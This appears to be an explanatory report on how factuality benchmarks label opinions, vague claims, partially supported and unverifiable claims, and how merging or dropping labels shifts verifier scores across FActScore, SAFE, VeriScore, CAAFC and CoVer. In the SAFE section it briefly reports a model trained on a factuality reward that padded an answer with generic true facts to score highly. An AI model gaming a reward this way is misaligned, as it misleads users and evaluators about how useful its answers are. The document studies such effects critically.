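# Labeling unverifiable, subjective and partially supported claims in factuality benchmarks

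## What factuality benchmarks label, and which claims resist a true-or-false label

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs that mix correct and incorrect statements. Researchers build automated fact-checkers to measure this at scale, and they test these fact-checkers by comparing their verdicts with those of people. A meta-evaluation benchmark is a collection of statements with human verdicts, made to test the fact-checker rather than the model that wrote the text.

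The simplest set of verdicts is "supported" and "not supported", but many statements in model-written text fit neither well. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had annotators check 1,913 statements from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The evidence supported 48.6% of the statements and contradicted 13.1%. It did neither for 29.2%, and the remaining 9.1% were opinions and other sentences that no evidence could prove or disprove. Questions about rumors may well attract more unsettled answers than questions about a topic like geography, so the unsettled share will differ elsewhere. But the rule for combining annotations kept the last two groups small. One annotator who found decisive evidence outvoted two who had not, and a sentence counted as impossible to evaluate only if all three agreed.

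### From a long answer to a list of verdicts

Most automated fact-checkers follow a procedure that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) calls decompose-then-verify. A language model splits each sentence of the answer being checked into short statements, called claims. A search component looks for evidence for each claim in Wikipedia or on the web. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the claim and the evidence and returns a label. A last step combines the labels into a result for the whole answer, such as the share of claims labeled as supported.

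Benchmarks split text into claims because whole sentences are too coarse to label. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The model that splits the text also has to make each claim readable on its own, for example by rewriting "it opened two years later" to name the building and the year. How finely to split is a choice. When Magomere and colleagues compared several splitting methods on the same test sets, the average number of claims per input ranged from 1.66 to 22.92.

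A meta-evaluation benchmark goes through the same steps with people in the verifier's place. For JSFactCheckBench, Niwa and colleagues collected 170 answers to 85 questions and had a small language model split the answers into claims. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and one answer included the claim that a call normally incurs a fee. A search restricted to vetted websites produced up to ten pages per claim. Three annotators independently read the pages, chose a label and copied out the passage that decided it. For the ambulance claim, this was a statement that users currently pay nothing. The annotators' combined verdict, "refuted", is the gold label, which the benchmark treats as correct. Together, the three annotators spent about nine minutes on each claim.

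The verifier under test then receives the claim, with or without evidence, and the benchmark measures how often its labels match the gold labels. Evidence makes a large difference. On the same claims and gold labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 0.549 out of 1 without evidence and 0.770 when it was given the passage that decides the claim.

### Three questions behind one label

A single label often combines judgments about whether a claim can be true or false at all, whether the given evidence settles it, and whether it is true.

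Whether a sentence can be true or false depends on what it says, so a checker can often decide that before searching for evidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) reuses a prompt from the FactBench benchmark that instructs a model to judge from a claim's wording alone whether it is verifiable. Whether the evidence settles a claim depends on both the claim and the pages the search returned. Whether the claim is true depends on the world, and it can be true even if none of those pages address it.

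Labeling a claim "supported" implies that it can be true or false and that the evidence is enough to decide in its favor. The label implies truth only if the source is right. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, therefore prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" when a system uses evidence without checking it. Min and colleagues likewise define support relative to a source that the reader considers reliable, and make no claim about truth in general.

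A "not supported" label is much less informative than a "supported" one. In a two-label scheme, it covers false claims, claims the evidence doesn't address, and any opinions that weren't filtered out. Its meaning also varies between papers. For a human audit of 300 claims, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gave annotators a separate option, "cannot tell from evidence", and kept "not supported" for claims that the evidence contradicts in some part. Where the two annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels assigned by an automatic checker named VeriScore, but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Some of that gap may be checker error and some may be claims that the annotators found impossible to settle, but the two percentages alone don't separate them.

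The fact-checking pipeline in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses both schemes. It sorts claims into supported and not supported when it builds training data, and into true, false and not known when it evaluates the trained models.

Benchmarks need conventions even for deciding whether evidence settles a claim. For example, if a claim says that an agency has not announced something, web pages are unlikely to state that no announcement was made. Most claims are left unsettled when the evidence doesn't mention them, but JSFactCheckBench's annotators were instructed to label this kind of claim as supported if none of the candidate pages mentioned an announcement.

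### Five kinds of awkward claim

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the tram in Velmouth, an invented town, is worth taking. The answer could include any of the claims below.

"The tram is the nicest way to see Velmouth" is a subjective claim. It may not be true or false at all, and if it isn't, the other two questions don't arise. Guo and colleagues give "cubist art is beautiful" as an example of an uncheckable statement. Clear cases like these are easy to label, but the border is hard to draw. For *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators mark which sentences in chatbot answers contained a factual claim. The annotators' agreement rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 after practice and discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Written guidelines also differ. The FactBench prompt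 counts a conditional prediction ("if X were to happen, then Y would") as verifiable, while the JSFactCheckBench guidelines put hypothetical conditionals among the claims that nobody can evaluate.

A benchmark can also label whether an opinion has grounds. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, does roughly this. Of its 300 hand-labeled claims, 142 are subjective, and automated labels matched the human consensus on 90.1% of those, almost exactly the same rate as for the whole set. Opinions can be labeled this way because the label no longer means that the opinion is true.

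"The council extended the tram after the dispute" is vague because it doesn't specify which dispute or which extension. Like an opinion, it has no definite truth value, but adding the missing details would make it an ordinary claim. Often the problem appears only when a checker looks for evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric cars in which one guest, John Smith, favored government regulation. Splitting the sentence carelessly yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker may then find that he opposes regulation of health care and label the claim false, although this doesn't contradict the original sentence. They also argue that some vagueness is harmless. For example, the claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and so helped Bush to the presidency has only one plausible reading, and naming the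 court would not change the verdict.

Researchers disagree about how to label vague claims. The FactBench prompt labels them "not verifiable", along with opinions. The prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) has a separate label, "ambiguous", for statements that sound factual but lack the detail a researcher would need to look them up.

"The tram opened in 1998 with 24 stops" is partially supported if the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention the stops. The claim can be true or false, but the evidence settles only one half, so no single answer describes the whole. If the evidence shows that one half is right and the other is wrong, the claim is better described as mixed. The evidence then settles both halves, and the difficulty is whether to call the whole claim true or false. Guo and colleagues suggest splitting composite claims before anyone labels them. Min and colleagues prefer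 splitting to a "partial support" label, arguing that annotators would apply such a label subjectively and disagree.

*Peerify* provides some evidence for that worry. Automated and human labels differed on 29 of its 300 hand-labeled claims, and in 15 of these the automated label was "partially supported" where the humans had chosen "supported" or "not supported". But splitting claims is also a problem, because it has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson split the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags into one claim per state, and point out that one could keep splitting until reaching "California exists".

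The claim "The engineer who planned the tram first sketched the route on a napkin" has no evidence for or against it if no source mentions the sketch. It is still either true or false, and somebody may know which. A different set of pages could settle it.

"The tram carried four million passengers in 2019" has conflicting evidence if the operator's annual report says four million and the national statistics office says three. Such a claim is hard to label even though evidence is available, because the sources disagree. Vladika and Matthes (2023), in *Scientific Fact-Checking*, note that this is common in science, where studies of the same question can reach different conclusions. Many benchmarks do not allow for conflicting evidence. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that the pieces of information in their source do not conflict, and they chose biographies checked against Wikipedia partly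 because the assumption roughly holds there. Of 30 unsupported facts that they examined by hand, one resulted from Wikipedia contradicting itself about how many awards a director had won for a film. A benchmark can also hide a conflict when it combines annotators' labels. If one JSFactCheckBench annotator finds a claim supported and two find it refuted, a majority vote labels it refuted, just like a claim that all three found refuted.

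### Where the label sets came from

The earliest automated systems labeled claims true or false, a division journalists had already found too blunt. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, rates politicians' statements on a scale that includes "true", "mostly true" and "half true". In 2014, Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed that automated systems should predict ratings on such a scale and take their order into account. Later researchers often used the journalists' labels but ignored their order, according to *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018). Without the order, a system is penalized as much for rating a true statement "mostly true" as for rating it "false". Thorne and Vlachos also doubted that models could learn the scales, because the reasoning behind the ratings is complex and sometimes inconsistent. Composite claims cause part of this inconsistency.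 A politician who is right about unemployment and wrong about productivity may get "half true", which describes neither statement.

The scales also differ between organizations. Guo and colleagues report in their survey that fact-checking sites used between 2 and 27 labels, a range taken from *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019). *MultiFC* collected claims from 26 English-language sites, with 165 labels in total. These counts exclude labels that occurred fewer than five times; with those included, the largest set had 40. Some labels do not sit on a scale of truth. "Misattributed" concerns who said something, and "not the whole story" fits a statement that is true but misleading, such as "I have never lost a game of chess" from someone who has never played. Augenstein and colleagues decided against mapping the labels onto one another because the sites' guidelines often did not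 make clear how to do it.

A different tradition starts with *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Its three labels are supported, refuted, and not enough information (NEI), which is for claims that Wikipedia neither establishes nor contradicts. These labels describe the evidence for a claim rather than its degree of truth. Most scientific fact-checking datasets have followed this scheme, according to Vladika and Matthes, though they do not all define NEI the same way. NEI also became a catch-all for claims that fit neither of the other labels. Andreas Hanselowski and colleagues built a dataset from the website Snopes in 2019 and mapped the site's ratings "mixture", "unproven" and "undetermined" onto NEI, so a claim that was half true and half false received the same label as one whose truth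 was unknown.

### Scoring the verifier

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the verifier's label matches the gold label. It is easy to understand, but if most gold labels are "supported", a verifier can score high by returning "supported" every time without checking any claim. Thorne and colleagues prevented this by putting equal numbers of each label in their test set, so that guessing gets about a third right. Claims from real chatbot answers are seldom split evenly among the labels, so researchers who use them usually use other measures.

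Balanced accuracy is the share of claims that the verifier labeled correctly, computed separately for each gold label and then averaged, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Macro-F1 also gives every label equal weight, but it reflects a second kind of mistake. A verifier can miss refuted claims, and it can call other claims refuted. The F1 score for "refuted" is low if either mistake is frequent, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels.

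Choosing between balanced accuracy and macro-F1 can reverse a ranking. On one of the test sets in the comparison by Magomere and colleagues, the splitting method DyDecomp scored higher than the VeriScore prompt on balanced accuracy (77.42 to 73.70) but lower on macro-F1 (59.17 to 75.84). The two metrics can diverge like this when a verifier assigns a rare label too often, applying it to nearly all the claims that deserve it but also to many that don't.

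Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, who may be two annotators or an annotator and a verifier. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Peerify*, which uses four labels, automated labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of claims, for a kappa of 0.87. Basic kappa weights all disagreements equally, so a disagreement between "supported" and "partially supported" counts as much as one between "supported" and "not supported". When such one-step differences were counted as agreement, the plain agreement rate in *Peerify* rose to 97.0%.

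## How merging, dropping or forcing labels changes a verifier's score

Counting one-step disagreements as agreement raised the agreement rate in *Peerify*, although no label had changed. Benchmark designers face similar choices when a claim fits neither "supported" nor "refuted". They can merge its label with another, leave the claim out, or make the verifier pick one of the two labels. The effect of each choice on accuracy can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and it can be larger than the gap between two competing verifiers.

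### Merging two labels

Suppose a benchmark has the labels "supported", "partially supported" and "not supported", and the last two are merged in both the gold labels and the verifier's answers. Correct answers stay correct, and the only errors that disappear are those where the verifier gave one of the merged labels and the gold label was the other. Accuracy therefore rises by the share of claims with such errors. LLM-AggreFact, a collection of fact-checking test sets, merges partial support into "not supported".

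Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a table small enough to check by hand in *Verifiable by Construction*. They had fourteen language models answer clinical questions and back each claim with word-for-word quotes from medical guidelines. One of the fourteen, deepseek-v4-flash, also judged whether the quotes supported each claim. In a typical partially supported claim, a model recommended telling a patient about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to prevent preeclampsia. The quote confirmed the drug, the dose and the purpose, but didn't mention the starting week.

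To validate the judge, two of the paper's authors each labeled the same 70 claims without seeing the judge's labels. The first annotator's labels compare with the judge's as follows, where "neither" means that the quotes neither support nor contradict the claim.

| Annotator 1 | Judge: fully | Judge: partially | Judge: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Partially supported | 0 | 26 | 2 |
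| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 |

They agree on 64 claims. Of the six disagreements, four are between "fully" and "partially" and two are between "partially" and "neither", so the result of a merge depends on whether "partially" is combined with "fully" or with "neither". The first row of the next table comes from the paper, and the other two are calculated here from its counts.

| Labels | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
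|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 64/70 (91.4%) | 0.858 |
| "Partially" merged with "neither" | 66/70 (94.3%) | about 0.885 |
| "Partially" merged with "fully" | 68/70 (97.1%) | about 0.873 |

Merging "partially" with "fully" produces higher agreement than the other merge but a lower kappa, because kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. The annotator gives the combined label to 62 of the 70 claims, and the judge gives it to 60. Two raters who used the label that often would agree on about 78% of claims by chance, compared with about 50% for the other merge.

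Merging labels can even lower kappa. The two human annotators also agreed on 64 of the 70 claims, for a kappa of 0.853. Merging "partially" with "fully" raises their agreement to 67 claims (95.7%) but lowers kappa to about 0.776, again calculated for this report. Merging can also lower balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each gold label. A verifier that recognizes every supported and partially supported claim but no refuted ones scores 67% on three labels and 50% once the first two are merged.

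The figures in the table also depend on how Zhang and colleagues chose the 70 claims. They sampled by the judge's own labels, taking 30 "fully", 30 "partially" and 10 "neither". Of the 7,049 claims the judge labeled, fewer than 2% were "neither". Reweighting the sample to match the label mix of the full set gives an estimated agreement of 93.9% on three labels, 94.3% with "partially" merged into "neither", and 99.7% with "partially" merged into "fully". The last figure is only slightly above the 98.6% that a judge would reach by never answering "neither".

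The same merge nearly erases the differences between the models that wrote the answers. According to the judge, the quotes fully supported 79.0% of the cited claims from gpt-5-mini and 37.8% of those from claude-opus-5. Counting partial support as well raises the figures to 99.8% and 99.7%.

Someone who considers one-step errors less serious can penalize them less and keep all three labels. The paper also reports a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their distance on the scale. This kappa is 0.911 for the first annotator and the judge, higher than the basic kappa because none of their disagreements was between "fully" and "neither".

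### Leaving claims out

Let x be the share of claims that a benchmark drops, k the verifier's accuracy on the claims it keeps, and d its accuracy on the dropped ones. Accuracy is (1 − x)k + xd on the full set and k after the claims are dropped. Dropping them therefore changes accuracy by x(k − d), which is an increase exactly when the verifier is less accurate on the dropped claims than on the kept ones.

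If a fifth of the claims are ambiguous and the verifier gets 50% of those and 90% of the rest right, dropping the ambiguous claims raises its accuracy from 82% to 90%. But if that fifth is obvious opinions instead, and the verifier recognizes 98% of them, dropping them lowers its accuracy from 91.6% to 90%. ClearFacts, which leaves out ambiguous claims, is closer to the first case.

Excluding claims is guaranteed to raise a verifier's score if researchers choose which ones to exclude by looking at which ones the verifier got wrong. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026), a paper about a fact-checking pipeline, does something close to this. The pipeline splits a claim into parts and labels each part true, false or unverifiable. It labels the whole claim false if any part is false, and unverifiable if no part is false but at least one is unverifiable.

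The researchers suspected that some gold labels in their test sets were based on outdated or incomplete evidence. To find these, they gave three language models fresh evidence from Google and looked for claims where all three chose the same label and it differed from the gold label. They then removed those claims and scored the pipeline again. One of the three models, Gemma 3-27B, was also the model the pipeline used.

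On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 real-world claims, they removed 57 claims, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 88%. Deleting 57 errors and no correct answers would produce the same rise, since the 390 correct answers are 88.0% of the remaining 443. The same calculation roughly reproduces the gains on their other datasets. The largest gain was on HaluEval, a set of about 10,000 chatbot dialogues, where removing 2,196 items raised accuracy from 77.0% to 98.6%.

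Many of the removed gold labels may have been wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure could be circular, and they had three people compare the old and new evidence for 100 of the removed items without knowing the source of either. The annotators largely agreed that the new evidence was better. But the search could find only those wrong gold labels that had counted against the models. If a gold label was wrong and the models made the same mistake, the claim stayed in the test set and counted as a success.

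### Forcing a choice between two labels

A benchmark can also keep its partially supported claims and score them with two labels. Let p be the share of partially supported claims, a the verifier's accuracy on all other claims, and q the share of partially supported claims that it calls supported. If partial support counts as negative, the verifier is right about a partially supported claim whenever it doesn't call it supported, so its accuracy is

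(1 − p)a + p(1 − q).

With p = 0.3, a = 0.9 and q = 0.6, this is 0.63 + 0.12, or 75%. If the benchmark counts partial support as positive instead, the second term becomes pq and the same answers have an accuracy of 0.63 + 0.18, or 81%. If it excludes the partially supported claims, accuracy is a, or 90%.

The gap between the first two is p(2q − 1), so counting partial support as positive helps verifiers that call more than half of these claims supported and hurts those that call fewer than half supported. This can reverse a ranking, for example between the verifier above and a stricter one that is slightly worse on ordinary claims.

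| Verifier | Partial counts as negative | Partial counts as positive | Partial excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (a = 0.90, q = 0.6) | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Strict (a = 0.85, q = 0.2) | 83.5% | 65.5% | 85% |

The strict verifier wins by 8.5 points under the first convention and loses by 15.5 under the second. The table holds each verifier's answers fixed across conventions, but a prompt can explain the convention, for example by asking for "supported" only if the evidence establishes every detail. A capable model would then change its answers to the partially supported claims. Its score depends partly on whether the prompt included the rule, so a comparison between a verifier that was given the rule and one that wasn't is hard to interpret.

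### Answering "unverifiable" on a two-label benchmark

When a benchmark has no "unverifiable" gold label, a verifier that gives this answer is marked wrong every time. If it answers "unverifiable" on a share u of the claims and is right about a share b of the rest, its accuracy is (1 − u)b, or 81% with u = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Tossing a coin on the claims it called "unverifiable" would raise its accuracy to about 86%, so guessing scores higher than reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

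Researchers can avoid the penalty by converting "unverifiable" into one of the two permitted labels before scoring. Whether this helps depends on how common the replacement label is among the gold labels.

### Accuracy when most claims are refuted

In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a verifier of the same name that decides whether the evidence entails a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient, and returns "refuted" in the last two cases. They tested it on posts from the social network X whose Community Notes disagree. Community Notes are short comments in which users argue that a post is or isn't misleading, and which other users rate as helpful or not. Of the 33,686 posts, 27,445 have the gold label "refuted" and 6,241 have "supported".

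The researchers tested whether the notes' metadata alone could predict the labels by scoring a rule that doesn't use the text. The rule predicts "refuted" if and only if at least one note is marked both helpful and misleading. Its accuracy was 81.5%, but its balanced accuracy was only 50.0% and its macro-F1 was 44.9%. The researchers attributed the high accuracy to the uneven mix of labels.

All three numbers are identical to those of a verifier that answers "refuted" every time. It would be right about all the refuted posts, which are 81.5% of the total, and none of the supported ones. But the rule as described should label every post correctly, because under the paper's selection criteria every refuted post has a helpful note calling it misleading and no supported post does. The published scores don't fit that description, so they can't be used to tell whether the metadata reveal the labels.

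They are still useful as the scores a verifier would get by always giving the same answer. The table below compares them with the scores of the six verifiers in the paper's main comparison.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CoVer | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| Confact | 82.8% | 76.1% |
| Always "refuted" | 81.5% | 50.0% |
| ConflictRes | 81.3% | 71.8% |
| FactCheckGPT | 72.2% | 62.9% |
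| FIRE | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| FacTool | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Four of the six verifiers are less accurate than the constant answer, though all of them beat it on balanced accuracy. CoVer ranks first on accuracy but fifth on balanced accuracy. If the tested posts had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, its two scores imply that it recognized about 99% of the refuted posts but only about 30% of the supported ones. Confact recognized 86.5% of the refuted posts and 65.7% of the supported ones. CoVer's lead over Confact in accuracy was not statistically significant.

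CoVer also favors the common label in two other ways. It resolves ties between supporting and refuting evidence as "refuted", and its last step can turn "supported" into "refuted" but never the reverse. The researchers defend converting "insufficient" to "refuted" by arguing that insufficient evidence gives no reason to call a post supported. That is reasonable, but the conversion loses little accuracy on a test set where more than four in five gold labels are "refuted", and it could lose much more on a balanced set.

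The gold labels also involve forced choices. Users can mark a post as not misleading because it is accurate or because it is satire or a personal opinion, and these marks help decide which posts count as "supported". Two of the researchers examined a sample of conflicts by hand and found that a third were about whether the post needed a note at all, often because one side considered it satire or opinion. A verifier can therefore lose points for sensibly declining to call an opinion supported.

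A pilot experiment added a third label for posts with both supported and unsupported parts. CoVer's accuracy was 80.6%, lower than with two labels, while its macro-F1 was 68.0% in both cases. One would expect accuracy to fall when a merged label is split. But the researchers built the new labels from the verdicts on each post's parts, so the pilot changed more than the number of labels.

### Does label merging explain CAAFC's results?

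Eldifrawi and colleagues merged labels so that every dataset would fit their pipeline's three answers. In AVeriTeC, they combined "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" into "unverifiable". In FACTors, a set of 5,000 claims, they counted "misleading" and "partially true" as "false". These changes might give the pipeline an advantage over earlier systems scored on the original labels. The researchers argue that testing one system on several datasets requires a common set of labels, and that the pipeline's written justifications supply the detail lost in merging.

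The researchers conclude that label merging can't explain the pipeline's gains, mainly because the pipeline also scored higher than the best earlier systems on the two other datasets, CoverBench and DiaHalu. These datasets have only two labels, so the pipeline should get no credit for any claim it calls unverifiable.

The penalty they describe is real in principle, but it doesn't show up in their DiaHalu results. The test used 245 conversations, 122 factual and 123 containing false statements. The published precision and recall imply that the pipeline labeled 65 conversations factual and 180 false, which accounts for all 245, so none was scored as "unverifiable". The pipeline labeled 172 conversations correctly, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

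One DiaHalu example suggests how opinions came to be labeled "true" or "false". In a conversation about getting wet in summer, Gemma labeled the claim that people enjoy the feeling of water on their skin "false" because it was subjective. It labeled the claim that water sports can be fun "true", while noting that this was subjective too. One false part is enough to make a conversation false, so the final verdict matched the gold label. If Gemma had labeled the first claim "unverifiable", as its instructions allowed, the verdict would have been "unverifiable" and counted as an error. Gemma's labels for the two claims are inconsistent, but the paper presents the example as a success at detecting opinions stated as facts.

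Even if the pipeline lost points on the two-label datasets, we couldn't tell from that how much it gained from merging labels on the other two. On FACTors, the merge increased the number of "false" claims from 3,735 to 4,631. A system that always answers "false" would be right 74.7% of the time on the original labels and 92.6% of the time on the merged ones. The pipeline scored 87.0%, which the paper reports as an improvement on an earlier system's 84.9%. If the earlier system was scored on the five original labels, it had a harder task, and the 2.1-point lead is weak evidence of which system is better.

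Accuracy also understates how well the pipeline distinguishes between the labels here. After the researchers removed the disputed claims and used fresh evidence, its accuracy was 91.9%, still below the 93.3% that always answering "false" would achieve on the remaining claims. But its macro-F1 was 0.693, compared with about 0.32 for the constant answer, which is the same for every claim.

On AVeriTeC, the merged class contains 73 of the 500 claims. Before any claims were removed, the pipeline was ahead of one earlier system by 14 claims and another by 30. With the original four labels, it would have had to label each claim it correctly called unverifiable as either "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Fourteen errors in this step would have erased the smaller lead, and 30 would have erased both. The published scores don't show how many errors it would have made. Rescoring the earlier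 systems' answers with the merged labels would make the scores comparable.

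## FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore: two labels, and the removal of unverifiable claims

Rescoring works only if somebody recorded the finer labels. The best-known measures of factuality in long answers don't use them and count each claim only as supported or not supported. Later researchers usually build on three of these measures or compare their own systems with them: FActScore (2023), SAFE (2024) and VeriScore (2024). The three differ mainly in how they handle irrelevant statements and statements that fit neither label, such as opinions.

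### FActScore

Min and colleagues asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from memory, and PerplexityAI searched the web. InstructGPT then split each biography into claims, which the paper calls atomic facts, and annotators corrected the splits. A second group of annotators labeled a fact "irrelevant" if it clearly had nothing to do with the request. They checked the remaining facts against English Wikipedia and labeled each one "supported" or "not-supported". Two people labeled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's.

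The score of an answer y is

f(y) = (supported atomic facts in y) / (all atomic facts in y),

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Refusals don't count.

The published scores come out right only if irrelevant facts stay in the denominator, although the paper says these facts should be removed from the biography, which suggests that they don't affect the score. For example, 50.0% of ChatGPT's labels were "supported" and it answered 85.8% of the prompts, and 50.0 divided by 85.8 gives its score of 58.3%. The last column below gives approximate scores without the irrelevant facts. The first three columns don't add up to 100% because refusals make up the rest.

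| Model | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | FActScore | Irrelevant facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 42.5% | about 49% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 58.3% | about 65% |
| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 71.5% | about 85% |

PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT would grow from 13 points to about 21. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and FActScore treats these like errors. This treatment is harsh if the copied text is true. It makes more sense for the other kind of irrelevant fact, which depends on an earlier mistake. For example, if a biography credits someone with a novel they never wrote, a sentence about the novel's plot shouldn't improve the biography's score.

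The "not-supported" label also covers different kinds of claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's not-supported facts by hand and found only 13 that were each contradicted by a single Wikipedia sentence. In one of these, PerplexityAI gave 2023 instead of 2020 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen. Another seven were "page-level contradictions", which usually meant that Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true. For example, PerplexityAI claimed that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, but his page mentions no donations. Many annotators using FEVER's three labels would have chosen "not enough information" for that claim.

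Five of the 30 were subjective. PerplexityAI had copied a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, which predicted that his achievements would prove as heroic as those of his characters. Three more were annotation errors, typically because the supporting sentence was on a different Wikipedia page. The last two were an irrelevant fact and the case where Wikipedia was inconsistent.

The researchers chose biographies partly because they contain few opinions. FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably debate whether the source supports a fact, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, keeps this assumption. Splitting sentences makes the assumption more plausible for claims that are partly right, but not for opinions, which are still opinions after splitting. The five subjective facts would be about 2% of everything PerplexityAI wrote in its biographies,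 though this is a rough estimate from a sample of 30. The share is probably larger in answers to questions that ask for advice.

### SAFE

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, extended this approach beyond biographies. Their system, SAFE, uses a language model for every step and takes its evidence from Google Search. It splits an answer into self-contained facts and drops those that aren't relevant to the question. It then searches for evidence on the remaining facts and labels each one supported or not supported.

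SAFE's relevance check doesn't filter out opinions. If somebody asks whether the Velmouth tram is worth taking, "the tram is the nicest way to see Velmouth" is relevant, so SAFE looks for evidence for it. Metropolitansky and Larson also point out that SAFE's prompts contain no instructions for sentences without factual claims.

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with FActScore's human labels on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then checked 100 randomly chosen disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 of them. If that rate held for all the disagreements, SAFE would have corrected the human label on about a fifth of all facts. The annotators weren't necessarily careless, because they had to judge by Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disagreements could use the whole web. An annotator who correctly found nothing about a fact on Wikipedia would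 be judged wrong if SAFE found another website that confirmed it.

Such cases seem to be common. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked the same biographies twice, once against web search results and once against passages from the person's Wikipedia article. The biographies came from a small Llama model and five versions of it that the researchers had trained to be more factual. For the untrained model, the average share of supported claims was 35.1% with web evidence and 14.0% with Wikipedia. The passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. The models' ranking also changed, with one trained model moving from slightly below the untrained one to significantly above it.

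Relevance checks can also remove too much. Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer, who later developed VeriScore, objected that SAFE's check discards many claims that a fact-checker could verify. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tests a similar filter, in which a language model judged whether each claim was relevant to the prompt. Where two human annotators agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

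Omitting the relevance check also causes a problem, because irrelevant claims can raise the score. In the same experiments, one model was trained with a reward based mostly on the share of supported claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it said it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The evidence supported almost all of this, and the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

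### VeriScore

VeriScore drops the relevance check and tries to extract only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reproduces VeriScore's definition of a verifiable claim. The claim must describe a single event or state, such as the founding of a company or the location of a town. It must include the details needed to identify the people, places and times involved, and reliable outside sources must be able to confirm it. Personal experiences, opinions, hypotheticals, suggestions, advice and instructions don't qualify.

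In VeriScore, a language model reads each sentence of the answer, with the whole answer as context, and returns either a list of verifiable claims or "no verifiable claim". Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a second model compares the claim with the results. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), which adopted VeriScore's verdicts, gives the three verdicts as supported, refuted and insufficient.

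If C is the number of verifiable claims in an answer and S is the number of supported ones, precision is S/C. A refuted claim and a claim with insufficient evidence each add one to C and nothing to S, so they lower precision by the same amount.

Precision alone would reward an answer with one safe claim, so VeriScore takes the harmonic mean of precision and a measure of recall based on K, the median number of claims per answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* defines recall as S/K, capped at 1, where S is the number of supported claims. Rajendhran and colleagues print it as C/K, where C also includes unsupported claims, so adding an unsupported claim can raise the score. For example, if 9 of an answer's 10 claims are supported and K is 20, one more unsupported claim raises the score from 0.643 to 0.658 with C/K but lowers it from 0.600 to 0.581 with S/K. An opinion that was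 extracted as a claim and labeled unsupported would have the same effect.

Suppose a chatbot's answer about the Velmouth tram yields 20 statements. The evidence supports 14, but two of those are about trams in general and don't address the question. The evidence contradicts one statement and doesn't mention three others. The last two are opinions. If each measure works as designed and has the same evidence, the share of supported claims depends on which statements the measure removes.

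| Measure | Two opinions | Two off-topic facts | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Count as not supported | Count against the answer | 12/20 (60%) |
| SAFE | Count as not supported | Removed | 12/18 (67%) |
| VeriScore | Removed | Count as supported | 14/18 (78%) |

VeriScore makes about 60 model and search calls per answer, so Rajendhran and colleagues later trained a small model, VeriFastScore, to do the same work in one pass. It returns only two labels. A claim is "unsupported" if the evidence contradicts or omits even one of its details, so this label also covers partially supported claims.

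### Claimify and sentences with more than one meaning

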